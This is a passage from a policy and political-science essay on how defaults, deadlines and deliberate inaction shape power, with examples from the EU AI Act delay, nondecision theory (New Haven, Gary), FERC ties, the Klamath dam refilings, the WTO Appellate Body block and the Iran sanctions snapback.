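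The whole program would end twelve years after it began. The bill also provides a way to make temporary waivers permanent. Each year the director would send Congress a list of the rules that companies had safely operated without, and Congress could repeal or amend them under a fast-track procedure within 60 legislative days. If Congress did nothing, the existing rules would stay in place, unlike at the earlier steps, where inaction does not protect them.

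### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

A start date has the opposite default to a sunset clause, since inaction brings a rule into force instead of ending it. The EU AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. If nobody had acted, companies selling software for hiring, lending or policing would have had to comply from that day. AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, had another year.

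The date depended on preparations that fell behind. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. Without one, it has to decide for itself what counts as, say, adequate accuracy, and the regulator may disagree. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

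In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed that the rules start only after the Commission had formally decided that enough support was available for companies. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, would then have six months to comply, and AI in products would have twelve. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would apply anyway on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products.

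The plan's attraction was that companies would not have to follow rules before anybody had explained them. But it gave the Commission a lot of control over when the rules would start. "Support" could include the Commission's own guidelines as well as standards, so the Commission could have started the countdown without waiting for the standards bodies. It could also have delayed the rules for over a year by not deciding. The plan set no deadline for the decision, so a company in the spring of 2026 would not have known whether to be ready in twelve months or twenty.

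The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the idea in a May 2026 compromise and chose fixed delays instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). They used the Commission's two backstop dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays in explaining the new timetable. A fixed date clearly helps with the first.

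The legislators adopted the final text on June 29, according to the law firm Cooley, and published it on July 24. It took effect on July 27, six days before the old rules would have applied. If the dispute had lasted another week or two, the duties could have taken effect in countries that had nobody to enforce them.

The designs differ less than the long negotiation suggests. The table shows when the rules for stand-alone systems would start. The middle column gives the start date if the Commission found on December 1, 2026 that enough support was available.

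| Design | Support confirmed on December 1, 2026 | Support never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission's proposal | June 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| Law as adopted | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| Readiness test with no backstop (hypothetical) | June 1, 2027 | Never |

If the standards never come, companies must comply without them from December 2027 under both the Commission's proposal and the adopted law. The adopted law's fixed date is more lenient, because it gives companies the full delay even if the standards are finished early. Only a readiness test with no final deadline would let missing standards block the rules for good. Such a test would also be risky because industry experts help to write the standards, and their employers might be in no hurry to see them finished.

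The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Each postponement exempts more systems in this way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

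The deadline did force a real review to some extent. Legislators used the same regulation to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and they refused the Commission's request to drop a registration duty. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, still took effect in August 2026, though generators already on the market got four extra months to add machine-readable marks. But for the high-risk rules, the approaching deadline mainly led legislators to postpone it. The regulation requires the Commission to have the guidance and other support ready "in due time" but sets no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument and cite this postponement as a precedent.

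### What makes a date produce a review

Texas and the states that gave up on sunset laws had the same sort of deadline. One difference is that Texas has staff whose job is to do the reviews. In Congress, the work falls to committees that have other work and whose chairs can refuse to do it. If Congress put an expiry date on an AI law, it could have CAISI or its own auditor, the GAO, review how the law had worked. A reviewer that also runs the program is a worse choice because it would be judging its own work. The SANDBOX Act has this problem, since the director who promotes the waivers also renews them.

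The evidence also has to arrive while there is time to use it. The EU schedules this well for the Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each five-year term ends, which gives the Parliament and the Council six months to read the report before their deadline for opposing a renewal. But the power renews automatically if neither objects, so they face no consequences for ignoring the report.

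An expiry date therefore forces a decision only if the lapse would hurt somebody who can prevent it. When the cybersecurity law lapsed, companies lost their legal protection, but Senator Paul lost nothing and gained a chance to get an amendment. When Section 702 lapsed, even the intelligence agencies lost little at first. In Europe, the approaching date threatened companies in every member state and was embarrassing for governments that had not set up their authorities. Those governments had votes in the Council, and the new law arrived in time.

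If a lapse would be disastrous, legislators will renew almost any law at the last minute without reading it, so making expiry more painful does not always help. An expiry date may work better if each side loses something when the law lapses. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require large developers to have independent audits and would stop states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects. As drafted, both provisions are permanent. If Congress made them expire after five years, developers would risk the return of state regulation and safety campaigners would risk losing the federal audits, so both would have a reason to negotiate and bring evidence. A single committee chair with an unrelated grievance could still delay a decision.

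## When is inaction an exercise of power?

Senator Paul held up the cyber threat-sharing law openly and said what he wanted in return, so he was clearly exercising power. When a regulator never considers halting a model or a legislature never debates a safety law, it is harder to tell whether anyone exercised power. Somebody may have kept the matter off the agenda, or nobody may have cared enough to raise it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these cases apart, mostly using evidence from American cities.

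### Two faces of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and treated the people whose proposals succeeded as the most influential. Different people succeeded in each field, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

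Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this method counts only the conflicts that take place. They described a second face of power besides winning votes, which is keeping a matter from coming to a vote. They took the idea from E. E. Schattschneider, who argued that the rules and customs of any organization make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard. He called this the "mobilization of bias". Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes his summary: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

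Bachrach and Baratz disagreed with Dahl partly over why a citizens' commission in New Haven never objected to the mayor's redevelopment plans. The mayor, Richard Lee, had set up the commission with prominent citizens, including many businessmen. Dahl took the lack of objections as one sign that business did not control redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission, or the interests behind it, might be so powerful that Lee proposed only what it would accept.

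Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, replied that Lee had won over the businessmen, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven saw the commission as controlled by the mayor. Wolfinger had observed Lee's administration firsthand. He also noted that the city's redevelopment program came to about $790 per resident in 1966, compared with an average of $54 across all cities. The program's size suggests that Lee was bold, though downtown businesses may have wanted a large program. The commission's silence is consistent with Lee either controlling it or fearing it.

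### How a demand gets stopped

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. In their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, they described several ways of doing it:

- Threats, which range from violence to the loss of a job or a contract.
- Co-optation, which means giving the challengers a place inside the system. In Baltimore, the mayor used appointments and task forces to stop the demands of Black residents from becoming a political danger.
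- An appeal to an existing rule or custom, such as sending a proposal to a committee for further study.
- A change in the rules that makes the demand harder to raise next time.

Often none of these is necessary, because people expect to lose and keep quiet. Bachrach and Baratz give an example from Springdale, the invented name of a small town in a 1958 study. The school administrators kept their grievances to themselves because the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and its leaders held rural values that the administrators did not share.

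When a decision must be unanimous, the default outcome is no change, because one person's objection can block it. The rule made speaking up look pointless, and the town's leaders did not have to refuse anything.

A review clock can work the same way. Suppose a CAISI scientist suspects that our developer's model is dangerous but needs two more weeks of tests, and the head of the office wants the model released. Under proceed-by-default, the head can move the scientist to another file and wait for day 31. Under halt-by-default, a head who dislikes the developer can leave the file unreviewed. Either head gets the outcome they want without having to defend it. The scientist, knowing this, might not mention the suspicion at all.

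"Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963) treats deliberately not acting as an ordinary decision, so leaving a file in a drawer on purpose would not count as a nondecision. The paper reserves that term for cases where the existing rules and values stop a grievance from becoming an issue at all. *Power and Poverty* (1970) widened the definition to any decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, which would cover leaving the file in the drawer.

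### The dirty air of Gary

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) looks for evidence of this kind of power by examining why some American cities took up air pollution much later than others. Differences in population and in how dirty the air was did not fully explain the delay, so Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago took action in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

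US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. As Lukes recounts the study, US Steel hardly intervened in Gary's politics. For years nobody there raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected the company to oppose them. When activists finally did, US Steel's executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and did nothing. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" one activist recalled. The issue reached the agenda largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have acted, and even then the company's reputation influenced what went into the ordinance.

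Crenson could not observe what Gary would have done without US Steel, so he used East Chicago for comparison. He checked his explanation against interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry said nothing about it. One reason is that a few companies pay for clean air, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone. Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore pollution, so promoting one issue could push another aside.

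The comparison between the two cities has a weakness, because Gary also had a strong party organization and East Chicago did not when it acted. Crenson found that strong parties generally held the issue back too, since clean air gave them few favours to hand out. The evidence from the 51 cities helps, but it relies on industry's reputation for power, which is a matter of opinion. Leaders in a city that had done nothing about pollution may have inferred that industry was powerful. Inaction and a reputation for power would then be correlated even if industry did not cause the delay.

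The people of Gary may instead have put their jobs first. Baldwin points out that Lukes, who treats the case as a model of how to study power, repeatedly assumes that cleaner air would not have cost jobs. If it would have, a steelworker who kept quiet about pollution may have been making a reasonable choice. But East Chicago's steelworkers faced a similar choice, and their city acted on pollution thirteen years before Gary did. Unlike East Chicago, Gary had a single employer that could hurt the whole city by cutting back, so the fear of losing jobs may itself have been the source of US Steel's power.

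In an essay first published in 1974, Lukes went further than Bachrach and Baratz, who had looked for people with a grievance who could not get a hearing. He argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want, so that they never have the grievance. This is his third dimension of power. Americans expect a new drug to need approval but are used to companies releasing software whenever they like, so a rule that allows AI models to be released by default may seem normal to them. Their acceptance of the rule would reflect an exercise of power only if somebody had encouraged the habit and could have done otherwise. In a 2005 edition, Lukes conceded that power over people need not harm them and that their interests often conflict with one another.

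### The trouble with non-events

Nelson Polsby thought the approach was hopeless. For every event there are infinitely many things that might have happened instead, and a researcher who picks out the important ones will tend to pick those that suit their own politics. Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts a protest and none occurs, we can't tell whether somebody prevented it or the theory was wrong.

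Wolfinger also objected that under the 1970 definition, a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. In an odd example from the Baltimore study, the city's most important business association warmly supported racial integration, and Bachrach and Baratz counted this as a nondecision because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart. If helping a cause counts as suppressing it, it is hard to think of any evidence that would show an absence of power.

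Springdale can also be read as showing that fear of how others will react can restrain officials as well as silence the weak. According to Wolfinger, the village board gave in when a local club gathered enough support for a proposal, because board members were afraid of facing rival candidates.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) also criticizes the theory for not separating covert control by particular people from a general mobilization of bias. The distinction is important for defaults because a biased procedure, unlike covert control, may have no culprit. The people who wrote it could be dead, and those who benefit from it may never have noticed it. A drug company gains from the rule that lets a trial start on day 31, but that doesn't mean it has exercised power over the FDA.

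### What would count as evidence

Bachrach and Baratz accepted that nobody can see a nondecision, but replied that a researcher can see the grievance and the rules that keep it off the agenda. They later added that if there is no conflict, open or hidden, researchers should presume that people agree. Lukes rejected that presumption, but asked for grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and for an account of how somebody stopped them. He also pointed out that power may exist in a particular case even if it is hard to prove.

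One can draw three tests from this exchange. Somebody must have a grievance that an outsider can identify without inventing it. Somebody else must have a motive for keeping it off the agenda. A traceable step must also have kept it off, such as a threat, a reassignment or a committee that never met. The Gary case easily meets the first two tests but is weaker on the third, because US Steel did so little and the evidence for its influence rests on the comparison with other cities.

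Lukes would add that the actor must have been able to know what it was doing. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists didn't realise the danger but could have. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By the same reasoning, a legislator who gives an understaffed office 30 days to review each model can't plead ignorance if the office's staffing figures were available. If the staff left years after the law passed, the legislator could fairly say that nobody had foreseen it, and the question would be who left the deadline unchanged.

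### When the rule stays the same

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, studied American social programs that had survived attempts to cut them. He argued that many had come to protect people less well through policy drift, meaning that the risks people faced had changed and the programs had not. Most scholars had taken the programs' survival as a sign of stability.

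The federal minimum wage is a simple example. In 2007, Congress passed a law that raised it in steps to $7.25 an hour by 2009. Congress had not changed it again by the end of 2025, although prices had risen by about half. A worker on the minimum wage could therefore buy about a third less than in 2009.

Drift suits people who want to weaken a law but lack the votes to repeal it. *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005) notes that large changes such as abolishing a program are extremely difficult in the United States because so many people can block them. The same obstacles make it hard to update an outdated law, so its opponents only have to stop the amendment, which attracts far less attention than a vote for repeal.

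AI laws that define frontier models by training computation could quickly drift in either direction. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold, making the law looser. But as computation gets cheaper, more companies could cross the threshold with fairly ordinary models, making the law stricter. An industry lobbyist might therefore want to block an update in the first case and demand one in the second. Drift is an exercise of power only if somebody saw the threshold becoming outdated and stopped others from updating it, and is otherwise neglect.

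### Why policymakers do nothing

*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) narrows Polsby's infinite set of non-events by counting inaction only where policymakers had a plausible alternative within their actual or potential responsibility. It sorts such inaction into five types. The examples in the last column of this table are hypothetical.

| Type of inaction | Why policymakers do nothing | Possible example for frontier models |
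|---|---|---|
| Calculated | They prefer to wait, or acting would endanger another goal | Legislators wait for better tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Ideological | They believe government should stay out | Legislators trust customers and insurers to punish unsafe developers |
| Imposed | Opponents or a stalemate make action hopeless | A senator drops a bill that cannot get enough votes |
| Reluctant | They lack the money or the tools | Congress leaves out mandatory testing because CAISI could not carry it out |
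| Inadvertent | The problem never comes to their attention | Staff soften a warning before it reaches senior officials |

Imposed inaction is the type closest to what Bachrach and Baratz had in mind, because somebody else's power causes it. But power can also contribute to the other types. A legislature may have no money for testing because opponents of testing cut the budget. Its inaction would then look reluctant to anyone who started watching after the cut.

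McConnell and 't Hart warn that the labels for types of inaction are open to dispute. When a government gives in to a powerful lobby, its inaction is reluctant, but it is also calculated, because the government is choosing the easiest course. Politicians also have an interest in which label is used, since waiting for better evidence sounds much better than being afraid of donors.

### The missing American law

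By late 2026 Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models. Somebody may have blocked such a law, or legislators may have failed to agree on one.

The grievance is easy to find in public demands for AI legislation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing scheme that September and introduced their evaluation bill two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for legislation in June 2026, and Obernolte drafted the FRONTIER Act in July. Unlike in Gary, where nobody raised the issue for years, people have raised this one repeatedly, in public and in detail, so anyone who wanted to keep it off the agenda altogether has failed. Somebody may still have stopped these demands at a later stage, between the introduction of a bill and a vote.

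Several actors have a motive for inaction. Developers avoid costs and delays if there is no law, though they might prefer a single federal law to many state ones. The president may have more to lose from legislation. Without a statute, his administration can restrict a model by private letter and review others under a framework it has not published. The FRONTIER Act would allow only one official to issue emergency orders on catastrophic risk, and would subject those orders to time limits and judicial review. An administration that values its freedom of action has a reason to let such a bill stall, whatever it thinks about safety.

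The clearest traceable threat came from a campaign group called Leading the Future. Its backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier models and was running for Congress. Other politicians could infer that they might be targeted too, much as Gary's politicians anticipated opposition from US Steel. But a politician who decides to keep quiet leaves no record, and I know of no evidence that the threat affected a particular federal bill.

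A committee can also stop a bill by never scheduling it. Every bill that has not passed lapses when a Congress ends, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first. An opponent who controls a committee's timetable can therefore block a bill without speaking against it. But the great majority of bills lapse, including many that nobody opposes.

The main difficulty with inferring power from a missing law is that the bill might have failed anyway. Suppose a contested bill has a 10% chance of passing in one Congress if nobody suppresses it and a 2% chance if somebody does. There will probably be no law in either case, with a 90% chance of none without suppression and 98% with it. Someone who initially gives suppression a 50% chance should raise that to only about 52% on learning that no law has passed.

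The rival explanations are also strong. Supporters of a federal law disagree about what it should do. OpenAI would not let CAISI block a release, Anthropic would let an agency intervene on limited grounds, and Hawley and Blumenthal would forbid deployment outside their program. Supporters also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. If they can't agree, the default (the "reversion point") is no federal law, and some of them may prefer that to the other side's version.

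Congress is also overloaded. It let Section 702 expire despite pleas from the intelligence agencies, and could not agree on a long renewal of a cyber law that nearly everyone supported. A new and disputed AI law should be harder to pass. But overload can't be the whole explanation, because Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which covers sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House vote was 409 to 2. Legislators largely agreed on the harm and who was to blame, but they do not yet agree on either for frontier models. Some have sincere doubts about how large the risks are, and others think early regulation would do more harm than good.

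California is the closest parallel to East Chicago, although the comparison comes out differently. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters there, yet in September 2025 the state passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If an industry's economic weight were enough to keep an issue off the agenda, California should have done less than Congress. This suggests that the many ways of blocking a bill in Washington matter more than the industry's reputation. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and the law that passed does not make developers wait for approval. Companies may have had more influence over the content of the law than over whether one passed, as US Steel eventually did.

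The closest scholarly analysis I know of is about industry influence on AI policy in general. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues reported in 2024 on interviews with 17 experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way companies influence AI policy. These informed opinions are worth taking seriously, but like Crenson's interviews, they are limited to who people think is powerful and don't trace the path of any one bill.

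On the public evidence, disagreement and the difficulty of passing any law explain most of the missing legislation. Ideological inaction explains some of the rest, since the administration openly opposes burdensome regulation. The case for hidden suppression passes the first two tests but is weak on the third. Emails between a committee chair and a donor could strengthen it, as could testimony from staff who were told to drop a bill.

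Lukes suggests watching what people do when those in power lose control, as Czechs experienced in 1968 when the communist government briefly relaxed its hold. A much milder test begins in January, when Democrats take over the Senate and its committees get new chairs. If a stalled frontier-model bill then quickly gets a hearing and broad support from both parties, that will suggest the old chairs had been blocking something many members wanted. If it stalls again under chairs who favour it, disagreement will be the better explanation. The test is imperfect because the election also replaced some of the members who vote on the bill.

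## How is deliberate inaction used as a tactic?

Nobody can yet show that anyone suppressed a federal AI law. Deliberate inaction is clearer in other cases, where a contract, a vote or official minutes record the decision not to act. The best-documented cases concern electricity, dams, trade and nuclear diplomacy.

### Why the default gives power

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how a default affects bargaining. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that voters will approve and alone decides what goes on the ballot. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending falls to a level set by law, called the reversion point.

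Suppose the budget can be anything from 0 to 10, and the deciding voter, whose vote makes the majority, wants 5. If the proposal fails, the schools get 2, the reversion point. The superintendent can get a budget of 8, because 8 is no further from 5 than 2 is. If the reversion point were 4, the voter would refuse anything above 6. If it were 5 or more, the superintendent could not get any increase. These figures assume that the voter minds overspending as much as underspending, but Romer and Rosenthal's general result, that the proposer can get more when the reversion point is worse for voters, doesn't need that assumption.

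A lower reversion point (the budget that takes effect if no proposal passes) can therefore lead to higher spending. Romer and Rosenthal drew this conclusion about the sunset bills then before Congress, which would have cut agencies' budgets to zero unless Congress renewed them. Supporters wanted to discipline the agencies. But if most legislators could not accept zero funding for the courts, for example, an agency that controlled the proposal could ask for more than legislators would otherwise have given it.

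Oregon later provided a test of the theory. Its school districts had reversion points based on their 1916 spending, many of them at or near zero. From 1987 to 1990 the state instead guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point. Two of the three had devised the theory they were testing, but the change in the law makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor districts.

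The 1978 model allows only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. The proposer then gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default, provided the policy has enough parts to trade against each other. A default therefore matters most when a deadline leaves no time for another round.

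Someone who prefers the reversion point has an easier task than the superintendent. A taxpayer who wants a budget of 2 only has to keep any other budget from passing before the deadline, and doesn't have to draft a proposal or persuade the deciding voter. This is the agenda control Bachrach and Baratz described, with a deadline added.

### A tie over electricity prices

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. It has five seats and decides by majority. When a grid operator files a new market rule, the rule takes effect after 60 days unless FERC acts.

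PJM, which coordinates the power supply for about 65 million people, filed such a rule on July 30, 2021. It concerned the lowest price that some power plants may bid in the auctions that pay them to be available in future years. Lawyers had expected a FERC order from December 2019 to keep most state-subsidized renewable plants from winning these payments (Skowronski, 2021, *PJM Revisions to MOPR Go Into Effect*). PJM's new rule would let most of them compete again. One FERC commissioner left at the end of August, and the other four split two to two. FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) announced on September 29 that the rule was in force.

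The rule helped subsidized nuclear and renewable plants and hurt gas and coal plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear, Renewables Get Power Market Boost in FERC Deadlock* (2021). Because a tie let the rule take effect, the two commissioners who favoured it got all of it without winning a third vote, which might have required a concession. A new interstate gas pipeline, by contrast, needs FERC's express approval, so the same tie would have stopped it, and its two opponents would have had no reason to compromise.

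There is no public evidence that anyone arranged the tie. FERC's chairman had openly pressed for a new rule that spring, and all four commissioners may have voted for what they thought the law required. But the case shows why someone might want to prolong a deadlock, for instance by delaying the appointment of a fifth commissioner.

A tied vote at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) once also protected the winning side from court review. In 2014 a tie let the disputed results of a New England auction stand, and consumers had to pay the resulting prices. Two years later a federal appeals court refused to hear a challenge because FERC had never issued an order.

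Congress closed that gap in 2018. When FERC fails to act because of a tie or a missing quorum, each commissioner must now explain their view in writing, and opponents can challenge the outcome as if FERC had issued an order. All four commissioners explained their views on PJM's rule, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM MOPR Replacement Takes Effect by Operation of Law* (2021). The losing side then asked FERC to reconsider. According to FERC, it did not act on that request in time either, so the request was considered denied by law.

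The case reached the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, which held in December 2023 that such outcomes count as final agency action, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Provides Guidance on Reviewability of Constructive Approvals*. The court also upheld PJM's rule, in what Utility Dive called the first court decision under the new law. A tie can still put a rule into force, but commissioners can no longer avoid giving reasons or keep the result out of court.

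### One letter a year

Under the Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a dam usually needs the state to certify that the dam will meet water-quality standards. The state must decide within a reasonable time, which can be at most one year. If it does not act by then, it waives the requirement, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can license the dam without the certification.

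The power company PacifiCorp owned several old dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its licence expired in 2006, but it could keep running the dams on one-year interim licences while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) considered a new one. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading them would probably have cost more than it was worth. In 2010 the company signed an agreement with both states, farmers, conservation groups and some Native American tribes to retire the lower dams by 2020.

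The agreement required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its certification requests as often as necessary to keep the one-year limit from expiring. Each year it sent a one-page letter withdrawing the request and resubmitting it unchanged, so no request was ever a year old and the states never appeared to be late.

The delay suited everyone who had signed. PacifiCorp could run the dams without modernizing them, the states kept their authority over the water, and the conservation groups preserved a plan to remove the dams. But the Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed, and in 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost that authority. FERC refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request that started a new one-year period.

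In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Tribe. It found that the letters were "not new requests at all" and that the states had waived their authority through "deliberate and contractual idleness". The file had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. The case differs from Frances Kelsey's use of incomplete files to restart the clock on thalidomide, because she was still waiting for evidence.

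Under the remedy, the states lost their power to set conditions on the dams, but PacifiCorp, which had written the letters, lost nothing directly. FERC later approved the removal of four of the dams, and crews finished the work in 2024.

The ruling mattered beyond the Klamath because 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC at the time of briefing were waiting for a state's certification. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in December 2019. That month, FERC confirmed that New York had waived its authority over the Constitution gas pipeline, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

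Some applicants then tried to use the ruling against states that had given them more time. The village of Morrisville, Vermont, twice withdrew and refiled a request for its hydroelectric project while it negotiated over the conditions. When Vermont imposed conditions the village disliked, the village argued that they were void because the state had lost its authority through the refiling. Judge Edwards (2025), in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, rejected this argument because the village had refiled in its own interest and not under a scheme with the state. Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected a similar claim by a California irrigation district.

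Whether a state loses its authority when an applicant refiles therefore depends on whether the state coordinated the delay with the applicant, which outsiders may struggle to prove. The Klamath parties had put their plan in a contract, but an official who suggests a withdrawal by phone leaves much less evidence.

The EPA (2026) finalized a rule on December 2 that bars states and Tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, accuses some states of having "weaponized" certification to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. Tribes had argued in Earthjustice's *Tribal Comments on Proposed CWA Section 401 Regulations* that *Hoopa Valley* and later cases already set the limits on refiling. A state that lacks evidence in the eleventh month will now have to decide with the evidence it has, or refuse the request and invite a new one.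 The announced ban covers requests by states and Tribes, so an applicant may still be able to refile on its own initiative.

### An appeals court without judges

Before the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995, governments had to adopt rulings on trade disputes by consensus, so the losing country could block them. The WTO's founders reversed this default. Members now adopt a ruling within 60 days unless all of them agree to reject it, which the winner is very unlikely to do. The main exception is an appeal, which delays adoption until the WTO's Appellate Body decides.

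The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Members choose the judges by consensus, so one country can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017 onwards, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Countries had done this with 32 rulings by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

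The tactic relies on opposite defaults for rulings, which take effect unless everybody objects, and appointments, which fail if anybody objects. The founders removed the losing side's veto over rulings but left a veto over the appointment of judges, which can have much the same effect.

On February 24, 2026, the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body for the 95th time. It also appealed to that body, which has no members to hear the appeal, after losing a case China had brought over American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the ruling "absurd" (The Daily Star, *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*). By late November, the proposal to fill the seats had failed 102 times, although 132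 members supported it (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

The United States openly accepts responsibility for this. It argues that the appeal judges invented obligations that members had never accepted, and it cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The USTR, the office that Greer heads, also complained that the judges repeatedly missed their 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. The treaty contains no default for a late appeal ruling, so the judges could miss the deadline and still keep the case. Other members shared some of the American concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, while the judges' defenders pointed to vague treaty language and a lack of resources.

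More countries benefit from the empty court than are blamed for it, because any country that loses a case can appeal to it. Indonesia, for example, appealed in 2022 after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

Nobody has ended the block. The EU and other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but this arrangement binds only the countries that join. In October 2026 members also discussed making panel rulings final. That would remove the appeal the tactic depends on, though the United States could presumably block this change too.

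Governments can also use inaction to avoid blame for a decision they are content to see. EU countries vote on whether to authorize genetically modified crops. In June 2026, votes on two soybeans and a maize produced "no opinion", meaning there were too few votes to approve or reject them, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). Such cases go to an appeal committee, and if that is also split, the European Commission has to decide. It has usually approved the crop. A government that abstains can therefore tell its voters that it never supported the soybeans, while its farmers can still import them as animal feed.

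### Turning the vote around

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but expected Russia or China to veto any Security Council resolution to do so.

The negotiators therefore made the return of sanctions the default. If a country in the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could then use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block them. Diplomats called this "snapback".

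Britain, France and Germany reported a breach by Iran on August 28, 2025. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, so Britain, France and the United States didn't have to use their vetoes. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

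The three European governments had to give written notice to start the countdown, so everyone knew who was responsible. They also had to do so before the snapback procedure expired on October 18, or they would lose the power to restore the sanctions in this way. Inaction therefore favoured Iran until they gave notice. After that, it worked against Iran, because the sanctions would return by default.

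Russia had agreed to this procedure in 2015, so snapback was less of a trick than the Klamath letters. Still, Iran, Russia and China called the European notice invalid and refused to recognize the sanctions. The default gave the Europeans a legal result they could not have won by an ordinary vote, but no new means of enforcing it against countries that disagreed.

### Could the same tactics work in AI oversight?

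Two AI cases have some record of why officials did not act. In one, the US Federal Election Commission split 3–3 in June 2023 on whether to invite comments on a petition from the advocacy group Public Citizen. The group wanted the commission to clarify that an existing ban on misrepresenting opponents covered deceptive AI-generated campaign material. Republican commissioners doubted that the commission had the authority to do so. It needs four votes to act, so the tie left the rules unchanged.

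Public Citizen filed again with a more specific request, and in August the commission voted unanimously to take comments. In September 2024 it decided not to write a new rule, but said that the existing ban applied whatever technology a campaign used. The first tie delayed the matter by less than two months, and the commission made its final refusal openly and gave reasons.

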